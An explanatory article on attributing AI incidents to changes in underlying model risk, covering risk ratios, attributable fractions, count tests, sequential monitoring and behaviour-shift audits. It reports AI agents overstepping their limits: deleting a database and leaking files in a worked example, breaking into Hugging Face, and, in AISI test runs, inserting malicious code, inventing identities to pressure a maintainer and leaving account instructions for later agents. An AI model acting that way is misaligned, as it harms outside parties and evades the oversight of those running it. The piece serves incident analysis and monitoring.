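# Attributing AI incidents to changes in underlying model risk, and how soon verdicts are reliable

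## What it means to trace an incident to a change in risk

Incident attribution in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of establishing why an incident happened and whether it means that the system has become more dangerous. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it or acted outside its permitted bounds. Attribution borrows from accident investigation, which reconstructs single events, and from epidemiology and climate science, which compare how often an event happens with and without a suspected cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents nascent, and most of the mathematics comes from older work on disease and weather.

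In a typical case, a company sells a software agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and replaces version 4 with version 5. Within a week, version 5 deletes one customer's database and emails another customer's confidential file to a stranger. Version 4 had a failure that serious about once every two weeks. Is version 5 more dangerous than version 4?

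### Six explanations for two failures

Version 5 may well be worse. But five other explanations fit the same two failures, and investigators have to work through all of them.

- Chance. If version 5 also fails about once a fortnight, and the failures strike independently, roughly one week in eleven will still bring two or more.
- More exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as sessions, agent runs or miles driven. Suppose the launch drew in new customers and weekly sessions went from 50,000 to 200,000. Four times the use brings about four times the failures with no change in the agent.
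- More reporting. The new version came with a button for reporting problems, and journalists are watching the launch. Some of version 4's failures may never have reached the company.
- Input shift, which is a change in what users or the environment feed to a system while the system itself stays the same. The new customers might have messier databases, on which version 4 would have stumbled just as often.
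- A fault in the harness or the servers. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions, instructions and an environment. Perhaps the release also switched on deletion without confirmation, or a misconfigured server now cuts off the end of long instructions, where the ban on deletion stood.
- A change in the model. Training has made version 5 more inclined to press on when it meets an obstacle.

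Several of these look the same from outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this the central difficulty of the investigator's job. What an investigator can settle depends heavily on access. In the paper's example, a provider with full access to its model traces harmful behaviour to tampered training examples. A regulator without that access can show that the behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or the inputs.

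Misidentifying the cause of an incident leads to the wrong repair. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned data in a memory store shared by several agents looked like misalignment, as if the model itself were pursuing bad aims. Operators who make that mistake will retrain the model when they should have quarantined the memory.

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that public debate confuses decisions made on faulty information with faults in the AI system itself. His main example of faulty information is the American missile strike of February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed 165 people. Some commentators blamed AI targeting, but a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a database that had listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Santoro points out that a human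 operator reading that database would have made the same mistake. A useful general test is to give the same inputs to a different decision-maker and see whether the failure goes away. His second example is less clear-cut. A widely used program for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of the cases at one American hospital system, which Santoro attributes to incomplete and badly coded patient records. One could equally argue that a hospital program that cannot cope with ordinary hospital records is itself defective.

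Often an incident has no single cause. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts to AI the meetings in which hospital staff review deaths and complications. It warns against choosing between blaming the system and blaming the clinician, because many events arise from a combination of the model, the user's reading of its output, the workflow and the institution's controls.

### From a count to a risk ratio

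The underlying risk of a system is the probability that it fails in a given way under stated conditions of use, whether or not it has yet failed. Nobody observes that probability directly, but a company can estimate it from the incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

Version 4 averaged half a failure a week in 50,000 weekly sessions, a rate of 10 per million. Version 5 had two failures in its first week, which is a rate of 40 per million if it also ran 50,000 sessions, but 10 per million, the same as version 4, if it ran 200,000. Whether version 5 looks more dangerous can therefore depend on its session count, which no incident report contains.

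Any claim that risk has changed also needs a baseline: the system, version or period against which one measures the change. The risk ratio is the probability of the incident with the present system divided by its probability with the baseline. Suppose that months of counting, among comparable customers, put version 5 at 30 failures per million sessions. With version 4 as the baseline,

$$RR = \frac{30}{10} = 3.$$

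From the risk ratio follows the attributable fraction, the share of incidents in excess of the baseline:

$$AF = 1 - \frac{1}{RR} = 1 - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Of every 30 failures with version 5, about 10 would have happened with version 4 anyway and 20 are extra. (Two failures in one week come nowhere near fixing a ratio like this; the example simply assumes that the company has counted for long enough.)

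### Why two thirds is not the probability that the change caused this incident

Without further assumptions, we can't tell the customer whose database was deleted that there is a two-thirds chance the upgrade caused the deletion.

For simplicity, suppose every session has a fixed outcome under each version, and the same million sessions run through both. Version 4 fails in 10 sessions and version 5 fails in 30. If version 5 fails in the same 10 sessions and 20 more, the upgrade caused 20 of the 30 failures. If version 5 instead fixed all 10 old failures and introduced 30 new ones, the upgrade caused all 30. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives the general result. It defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the event would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. If nothing else influences both who gets the new version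 and who suffers a failure, this probability is at least $1 - 1/RR$, with equality only if the change never prevents a failure. That assumption is sometimes reasonable for a drug or a poison, but it is nearly always false for a software release, because releases are partly meant to fix old failures.

If the risk ratio is 3, the probability that the release caused a given failure is somewhere between two thirds and one. If the ratio is exactly 1, the probability could be anywhere between zero and one. For example, a release that replaces ten old failures with ten new ones has an attributable fraction of zero, even though it caused every failure that customers now see.

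The lower limit, $1 - 1/RR$, holds only if the comparison between versions is fair. If customers with the riskiest jobs upgraded first, their jobs account for part of version 5's higher rate, and the true probability can be below the limit. Tian and Pearl give a correction term for this case, but computing it requires knowing how often the same customers would have had failures on the old version. Finding that out takes an experiment or a careful adjustment for the differences between customers.

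Timing is a separate problem, because a change can make incidents happen sooner without making them more numerous. The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagined a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years 24 of them develop leukemia, where 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess is 6, or a quarter of the cases. If the radiation triggered six new leukemias and did not affect anyone else, it caused a quarter of the cases. If it made every case come five years sooner, it caused all 24, though 18 of the men would have fallen ill within the 20 years regardless. Greenland and Robins call the excess as a share of all cases the excess fraction, and the share that the radiation caused the etiologic fraction (from etiology, the study of causes).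 They stress that more data would not separate the two, which requires knowledge of the mechanism. Similarly, on a long task, version 5 of an agent may delete at the tenth step a file that version 4 would have deleted by the hundredth, so there is no excess of deletions per finished task.

Two more of their cautions apply to AI incidents. When two causes must act together, as asbestos and smoking do in some lung cancers, each is fully responsible for the joint cases, so their fractions can add up to more than one. A failure that needed both version 5 and the new deletion permission is therefore attributed in full to each. Attributable fractions also depend on circumstances. The gene for phenylketonuria causes severe mental disability only where the diet contains enough of one amino acid, so the gene's share falls towards zero among people who eat little of it. Similarly, a ratio of 3 among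 customers who let the agent delete files may be 1 among those who do not.

The attributable fraction is still the right number for planning how many failures to expect and how many a rollback would prevent. For single cases, courts have often used a defensible shortcut, treating a risk ratio above 2 as meeting the standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl show that this errs on the cautious side when the comparison is fair, because a ratio above 2 then guarantees that the probability of necessity exceeds one half.

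### Which system acted, why it acted, and whether its risk has changed

An announcement that investigators have "attributed" an incident can mean any of these, and they need different evidence.

Finding which system acted depends on records, and it can still be hard when several agents cooperate. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes and adapts a method by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model reads the full log and identifies the agent and step responsible. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The 2026 paper instead spreads responsibility over all the earlier actions in proportion to how much each raised the danger, which suits incidents that build up gradually.

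Why a system acted as it did is a causal question about one event. *CARE* (2026), a framework for customer-service agents that learn from their own mistakes, investigates the cause before any retraining, because a confirmed failure does not by itself show that the model should change. Where feasible, its procedure replays the failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it keeps an "unknown" label when no cause stands out. That label matters because a model retrained to work around a broken tool keeps the workaround after the tool is fixed.

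METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, made a similar distinction after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder reported that METR separated the facts of an incident (which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active) from its root cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

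Neither kind of finding shows whether the risk has changed. An investigator can know that version 5 deleted the database and exactly which line in a file misled it, but would have to compare the two versions to learn whether version 4 would have done the same.

### Revealed risk and increased risk

Sometimes the comparison would show no difference, because the incident exposed a danger that had been there all along. In October 2023 a driverless car of Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a collision in San Francisco and, according to Fortune (2023), dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. In its recall filing with the American road-safety regulator, Cruise (2023) estimated that its collision-detection software could produce another crash with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. This is Cruise's own estimate and spans a factor of ten, but it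 applies to the software before the crash as much as after. The company learned more about the risk in October 2023, and that was sufficient reason to stop the fleet, though there were others.

The right remedy depends on this difference. If version 5's failures come from an increase in risk, going back to version 4 lowers it. But going back won't help if the failures come from an old weakness that a week of close attention revealed, and it may bring back problems that version 5 had fixed.

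### How climate scientists ask the same question

The most developed form of this reasoning is extreme event attribution, which studies whether and how much human-caused climate change influenced a particular heatwave, flood or storm. Researchers estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate, $p_1$, and in a counterfactual climate without human emissions, $p_0$. The risk ratio is $p_1/p_0$, and climate scientists call the attributable fraction, $1 - p_0/p_1$, the fraction of attributable risk. *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, from Inside Climate News, summarises research finding that the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave would have been nearly impossible before global warming, which puts $p_0$ close to zero and the fraction close to one. Some teams now produce such estimates soon after an event.

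As Li and Castro-Camilo (2025) note in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, researchers usually estimate both probabilities from climate simulations, because nobody can rerun the Earth without its emissions. The researchers repeat each simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions and count how often the extreme appears. But a model that handles ordinary weather well may still handle extremes badly, according to the US National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016). Li and Castro-Camilo found that the assumed statistics of the rarest events could change the verdict substantially, and that one widely used assumption tended to inflate it. *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), also by the National Academies, places the highest confidence in findings about extreme heat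 and cold, and the lowest in those about thunderstorms, tornadoes and other events with short records or small-scale physics.

Statistical studies of weather records generally leave out the event that prompted them, because counting an event that was chosen for being extreme tends to make extremes look more common than they are. The software company can avoid this bias by estimating version 5's failure rate only from the weeks after the two failures.

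The main difference is in AI's favour, because a company that has kept version 4 can run it hundreds of times in the situation where version 5 failed and count how often it fails. The counterfactual then comes from the actual old model rather than a simulation of it. But the company may be unable to restore the model's surroundings, such as the web page as it stood that day or the customer who answered the agent's question. A rerun also shows only what the old model does in the situation it reproduces. After an earlier crash, Cruise (2022) determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, but no one can derive a crash rate per mile from a finding about one collision.

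### The baseline can reverse the answer

Version 5, at 30 failures per million sessions, is three times as dangerous as version 4. If human staff doing the same work cause 90 such failures per million tasks, version 5 is also a large improvement over human staff, with a risk ratio of one third.

AI developers face this choice when they assess marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models as a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already noted that it was often unclear whether the baseline included existing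 AI systems and, if so, whether it included the company's own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the baselines as inconsistent.

A baseline that moves with the technology can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger for developers who compare a new model with the riskiest models already available, and recommends that they state whether their baseline is a world with or without modern AI.

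Ratios also leave out the absolute size of a change. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses this comparison to argue for stating risk increases in absolute terms. Total harm depends on exposure too. Williams and colleagues expect accidents such as harmful health advice to grow with the number of users, so a model with a lower accident rate than its predecessor can still do more harm in total if more people use it.

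The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to go back to version 4 needs to compare the current version with version 4. A hospital or regulator deciding whether to allow such agents at all needs to compare their failure rate with that of people doing the work without them. That comparison is hard because once an agent is available, people give it tasks that nobody used to do.

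## How many incidents a verdict needs, and how long the wait is

Version 5 of the imaginary software agent had two serious failures in its first week, where version 4 averaged one a fortnight. Chance alone brings version 4 a week that bad about one time in eleven. That figure comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If failures occur at an average rate $\lambda$ per unit of exposure, the probability of exactly $k$ failures in an exposure of $n$ is

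$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}.$$

For one week of version 4, $\lambda n$ is 0.5. The probability is then 0.607 for no failures, 0.303 for exactly one, and 0.090 for two or more.

The model assumes that every session has the same small probability of failure and that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Software failures often violate the second assumption. Suppose a faulty server causes version 4's failures, so that they always arrive in pairs, with one pair every four weeks on average. The average is still half a failure a week, but the chance of a week with two or more rises from 9% to 22%. A company can check for this by comparing the variance of its weekly counts with their mean, which are equal under the Poisson model. When failures come in pairs, the variance is twice the mean, and an investigator needs roughly twice as many failures to be equally sure.

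### What a clean record proves

Suppose version 5 had run for a while without any failure. Statisticians usually take the highest rate still compatible with such a record to be the one at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance. The probability of zero failures is $e^{-\lambda n}$, so

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

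This is the rule of three: after $n$ trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

A first week of 50,000 sessions without a failure would therefore show only that version 5's rate is below 60 per million, which is six times version 4's rate of 10 per million. Showing that version 5 is no worse than version 4 takes 300,000 sessions without a failure, or six weeks. If version 5 is exactly as safe as version 4, it has only a 5% chance of going six weeks without a failure. Even a version that is twice as safe would have only a 22% chance.

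Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars drove only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one. The same hundred cars could drive that in two months.

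### Comparing two counts

When both versions have failed, the usual test relies on the fact that, if their failure rates and exposure are equal, each failure is equally likely to have come from either version, like a fair coin toss.

Say version 4 had 2 failures and version 5 had 6 over the same number of sessions. The probability of six or more heads in eight tosses is

$$\frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} = 0.14.$$

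This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to version 5 if nothing has changed. Investigators conventionally want it below 0.05, so three times as many failures isn't enough here. A split of 0 against 5 is enough, because the probability of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, or 0.03. A split of 0 against 4 isn't quite enough, because its p-value is 0.06.

If the two versions have had unequal exposure, the same test works with a biased coin. Suppose version 4 had 13 failures in 26 weeks and version 5 had 2 in one week, with the same weekly traffic. If the risk hasn't changed, each of the 15 failures had a 1 in 27 chance of falling in version 5's week, and the probability that two or more did is 0.10. That is close to the 0.09 above, which treated version 4's rate as known exactly, so half a year of records is a fairly good baseline for judging one week.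 If traffic has changed, the coin's bias depends on sessions rather than weeks. With 200,000 sessions in version 5's week, the chance of each failure falling in that week rises to 4 in 30.

### How many failures are enough

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real, and a common target is 80%. For the coin-toss test at the one-sided 5% level, the number of failures needed, counting both versions together, is roughly

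$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\tfrac14} + 0.842\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{s - \tfrac12}\right)^2, \qquad s = \frac{RR}{1+RR},$$

where $s$ is the share of failures expected from the new version, 1.645 is the normal-distribution value for the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 the value for 80% power. For a doubling of risk, $s$ is two thirds and $N$ comes to 54.

The table also shows how long the agent company would wait if it ran the two versions side by side at 50,000 sessions a week each, with version 4 failing once every two weeks. The approximation is inaccurate at small totals, so the last two rows use exact binomial sums.

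| Risk ratio | Failures needed, both versions together | Weeks of running both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 153 | 122 |
| 2 | about 54 | 36 |
| 3 | about 23 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.5 |

A tenfold rise shows within a fortnight. A doubling takes most of a year, by which time the company will probably have released version 6. (The exact test needs a few more than 54 failures for a doubling, so the table is slightly generous.)

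If the company has a long enough record of version 4 to know its failure rate precisely, it only has to count version 5's failures, and it can detect a doubling with about 80% power after 18 weeks instead of 36. In those 18 weeks it would expect 9 failures at the old rate and 18 at double that rate, and it would count 15 or more as evidence of a rise.

Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than large deteriorations. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that they are 20% safer. That would take their fleet of a hundred cars about 500 years. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock add that even these figures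 are optimistic, because the human rate is itself an estimate and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

But it takes far fewer miles to show that cars are dangerous. If a fleet killed at ten times the human rate, about 26 million miles would be enough to show with 80% power that it was worse than human drivers, because by then it would probably have killed at least two people, while human drivers would have killed 0.3 on average. That distance is about one four-hundredth of what is needed to prove a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock are right that test driving alone can't prove safety, but a count of deaths can still expose a very unsafe system fairly early.

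### One death in about three million miles

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with a human operator at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018), Uber's cars had by then driven about 3 million miles autonomously, while human drivers in the United States averaged one death per 86 million miles.

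At the human rate, we would expect 3/86 of a death, or 0.035, in 3 million miles. The probability of one or more is $1 - e^{-0.035}$, about 3.4%, so a single death is statistically significant by the usual one-sided 5% convention. However, the two-sided 95% confidence interval, which is a little stricter, runs from about 0.7 to 160 times the human rate. An interval that wide is hard to act on, and it just includes the possibility that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers.

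The probability also depends on the mileage. An earlier Streetsblog article (2018), citing Forbes, reported that the programme passed 2 million miles in September 2017 and was adding another million every 100 days. That would put the total nearer 4 million by the crash, and the probability at 4.5%. The choice of denominator can distort the result more than this. Brian Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a system safety mailing list from a NASA address, tried the 485,000 miles that driverless cars had covered in California in 2017 and got a rate roughly 200 times the human one (the division gives about 175). Smith warned that the numerator was too small to be reliable.

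The human benchmark isn't quite the right one either. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber limited its testing around Tempe to 45 miles per hour and kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow. The benchmark's 86 million miles include faster driving, highways and that kind of weather. The operator was also there to prevent collisions, so the count measures the software and the operator together. And Uber's millions of miles cover the whole test programme, not just the software version that the NTSB identified as running at the time of the crash.

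Bayesian statistics handles a single event differently, by combining it with what one believed beforehand. The convenient way to express a belief about a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters that work like an imaginary earlier record of $a$ events in an exposure of $b$. After observing $k$ events in an exposure of $n$, the updated belief is a gamma distribution with $a + k$ events in $b + n$, and its mean is

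$$\frac{a+k}{b+n}.$$

Suppose two people both expected Uber's cars, on average, to be as dangerous as human drivers. One held this belief weakly, as if it were based on a tenth of a death in 8.6 million miles, and the other held it strongly, as if it were based on ten deaths in 860 million miles. Both then learned of one death in 3 million miles.

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary record beforehand | 0.1 deaths in 8.6 million miles | 10 deaths in 860 million miles |
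| Expected rate afterwards, relative to human drivers | 8.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Probability that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, before | 17% | 46% |
| The same probability, after | 90% | 58% |

The first person should now want the cars off the road, while the second has hardly changed their mind. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, so the verdict depends on the prior. (Insurers call the weight that new experience gets in this kind of average its credibility.)

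That doesn't make the priors equally reasonable. The strong one assumes as much knowledge as a fleet would gather over hundreds of millions of miles, and nobody had anything like that for a prototype in 2018. The weak one is odd too, because it puts most of its probability on cars that almost never kill anyone. A prior between them, but closer to the weak one, seems right, and on any such prior the death should have raised the estimated risk well above the human level. A commentator on the robotics site Robohub took a similar view, writing that the death might not reveal much statistically but had come uncomfortably early in the history of automated driving.

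Milder incidents are more common, so there are more to count, but they are a good substitute for rare, severe ones only if the two rise and fall together. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber's cars were in 37 crashes in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, which is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about a third either way. But an Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two of those crashes, so most of them are weak evidence about the chance that an Uber car runs someone over.

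The design of the software was better evidence than any of these counts. The NTSB found that whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions before predicting its path. The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. An investigator who finds a design fault like this can tell after one death that it can recur, but not how often.

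### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents practise hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

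Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4% by the Wilson method, which is more accurate than the textbook formula at small counts. This interval would be right only if the runs were 122 independent draws from one process, and they were not.

The total mixes seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Two came from a single Sol run and the rest from Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs. Its rate is 9 out of 43, or 21%, with an interval from 11% to 35%. Sol's is 1 out of 35, or 3%, with an interval from 0.5% to 14.5%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine clean runs leave an upper bound of 28%. These results therefore can't show that any one of the five is safer than Mythos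 5.

The strength of the evidence that Mythos 5 is worse than Sol depends on how many runs went wrong independently, which the published totals don't show. An exact test of 9 out of 43 Mythos runs against 1 out of 35 Sol runs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017, but it treats the runs as independent. AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If, for illustration, three of the nine Mythos runs went wrong on their own and the other six followed their lead, setting the six aside leaves 3 out of 37 against 1 out of 35, with a p-value of 0.33.

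The results also depend on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet state how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. No interval calculated from these 122 runs could show that, because it would cover only chance variation under the same conditions.

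### Watching a count week after week

All of these tests assume that someone fixes the amount of data in advance and looks once. A company monitoring its agent looks every week, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. If it tests each week's failures separately at the 5% level, it can expect 2.6 false alarms a year and has only a 7% chance of a year without any. Testing the accumulated record each week uses more of the data, but repeated looks still raise the chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary two-sided 5% test, that chance is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue.

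Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The investigator names two rates in advance, the old one $\lambda_0$ and a higher one $\lambda_1$ that would be worth knowing about. After $k$ failures in time $t$, the logarithm of how much more probable the record is at the higher rate is

$$L = k \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,t.$$

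The investigator declares a rise when $L$ goes above an upper limit, declares no rise when it goes below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps counting. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the limits are $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$ and $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$.

The agent's old rate is 0.5 failures a week, and the doubled rate is 1. Each failure adds 0.69 to $L$ and each week subtracts 0.5. After version 5's two failures in one week, $L$ is 0.89, about a third of the way to an alarm. Three more failures within the next few days would trigger the alarm. The test would have cleared version 5 if its first three weeks and a day had passed without a failure. If the rate really has doubled, the test takes about ten weeks on average to reach a decision, compared with 18 for the test that waits for a fixed amount of data. It is faster because it stops early when the evidence strongly favors one rate,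 but an unlucky run can still take much longer.

Wald's test assumes that the risk has been either high or low since counting began. But risk can change partway through the record, for example when a provider quietly updates a model or attackers discover a new technique. The usual tool for detecting such a change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps the same score $L$ but never lets it fall below zero, so a year with few incidents cannot push the score so low that it hides a later rise in risk. CUSUM has only an upper limit, which a company sets according to how often it will accept a false alarm.

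The detection delay is the time between a real change in risk and the alarm that reports it. If $T$ is the average time between false alarms that the company will tolerate, the delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T}{\lambda_1 \ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)}.$$

The denominator is the information per unit of time, meaning how fast the score climbs on average once the rate has risen. Consider a service that has one incident a week and tolerates one false alarm in two years, or 104 weeks. If the rate rises to two a week, the denominator is $2\ln 2 - 1 = 0.386$, and

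$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln 104}{0.386} = \frac{4.64}{0.386} \approx 12 \text{ weeks}.$$

About 24 incidents happen during those 12 weeks, twice as many as the old rate would produce. If the rate instead rises tenfold, the denominator is $10 \ln 10 - 9 = 14.0$ and the delay is a little over two days.

The formula is a first approximation, and it overestimates the wait for a doubling. It corresponds to an alarm limit of $\ln 104$, which produces a false alarm only once in eight or nine years. Lowering the limit until false alarms come once in two years, as intended, cuts the average wait to about seven weeks. With either limit, a doubling takes weeks or months to detect, while a tenfold rise takes days.

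Accepting more false alarms is a weak way to shorten the wait, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $T$. By the same formula, a company that accepted a false alarm every quarter instead of every two years, eight times as many, would still take between six and seven weeks to notice a doubling. Counting more events works much better. If the service also logged near misses, and these were ten times as common as incidents and doubled along with them, the delay would fall from 12 weeks to just over one. The agent company, with only half a failure a week at baseline, would take 24 weeks to notice a doubling.

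### Tests that remain valid whenever one stops

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one. A regulator that accuses a company of changing a certified model wants a stricter guarantee, that the probability of ever making a false accusation stays below 5%, however often it checks and whenever it chooses to stop.

One way to get this guarantee is to treat the evidence as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's chance of ever holding 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The investigator can check the fortune after every observation and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20. Wald's score is a case of this, since $e^L$ is the fortune of a gambler who bets on the doubled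 rate. Version 5's two failures in a week turn one unit into 2.4.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a separate program scores every answer for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, determines how to bet on the difference between the two sets of scores. The auditor needs to be able to send prompts to the models but doesn't need access to their internals.

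In their main experiment, they fine-tuned away the safety training of three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, saving ten damaged versions of each. They tested each damaged version against its original 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. Even the least altered versions of Llama 3 triggered the alarm in almost 80% of tests, and the more badly damaged ones did so after fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5%.

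Ordinary updates alter a model's behaviour slightly, so testing for any change at all is often too strict. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance. The auditor decides how large a difference is acceptable, and the gambler's winnings shrink accordingly. In one experiment they set the tolerance at the difference between giving Llama 3 bare translation requests and giving it worked examples. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model that translates much better, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 trials after 100 prompts. But the tolerance is hard to set exactly. When they set it at the estimated true difference between the original and a fine-tuned model, alarms should have been rare, but one model set off 3 in 24 tests.

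When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of harmless tasks, toxicity went up. The most toxic version had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. An audit limited to the behaviours that an update was meant to change would have missed this.

The test needs only 100 or 2,000 prompts, while detecting a doubling of the agent's failures takes 1.8 million sessions of each version, because every answer gets a toxicity score and so every prompt contributes evidence. A failure that happens 10 times in a million sessions contributes almost none until it occurs. It has a 2% chance of appearing at all in 2,000 sessions, and that chance would still be only 18% if the risk rose tenfold. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where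 a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger. The test also requires a way of scoring the behaviour, and they describe deception and deliberate underperformance as still hard to score. A test like theirs is therefore good for detecting broad changes in a model, and it can quickly show that an update altered more than its makers intended, but it can't replace counting failures when the harm is rare.

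### Incidents chosen because they were alarming

People examine the incidents that alarm them, and this selection distorts the statistics. Even if version 4's rate stays at half a failure a week, there is a 99% chance that some week in the year will have two or more failures, and a 53% chance that some week will have three or more. A company that picks out its worst week and then calculates how likely it was will nearly always get a low probability. The 9% for version 5's first week is less suspect if the company examines the first week after every release, whether or not anything goes wrong. If it looked only because a customer complained, the 9% is too low.

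The Uber calculation has this problem. Several companies were testing driverless cars in 2018, and the first death at any of them would have prompted the same calculation. If the industry had driven 10 million miles in total (a figure chosen for illustration), the chance of at least one death at the human rate would have been 11%, compared with 3.4% for Uber alone. The 11% figure is the fair one for judging whether driverless cars as a group were worse than human drivers. A judgment about Uber also has to account for the company having been picked after the crash.

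With enough attempts, very rare behaviour is almost certain to appear. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 20,000 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that cyber evaluations are "run many thousands of times" and reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. An incident from such a programme proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, but without the number of runs it is very little help in estimating how often the behaviour occurs. A rate from evaluations that favour the behaviour would also overstate its frequency in ordinary use.

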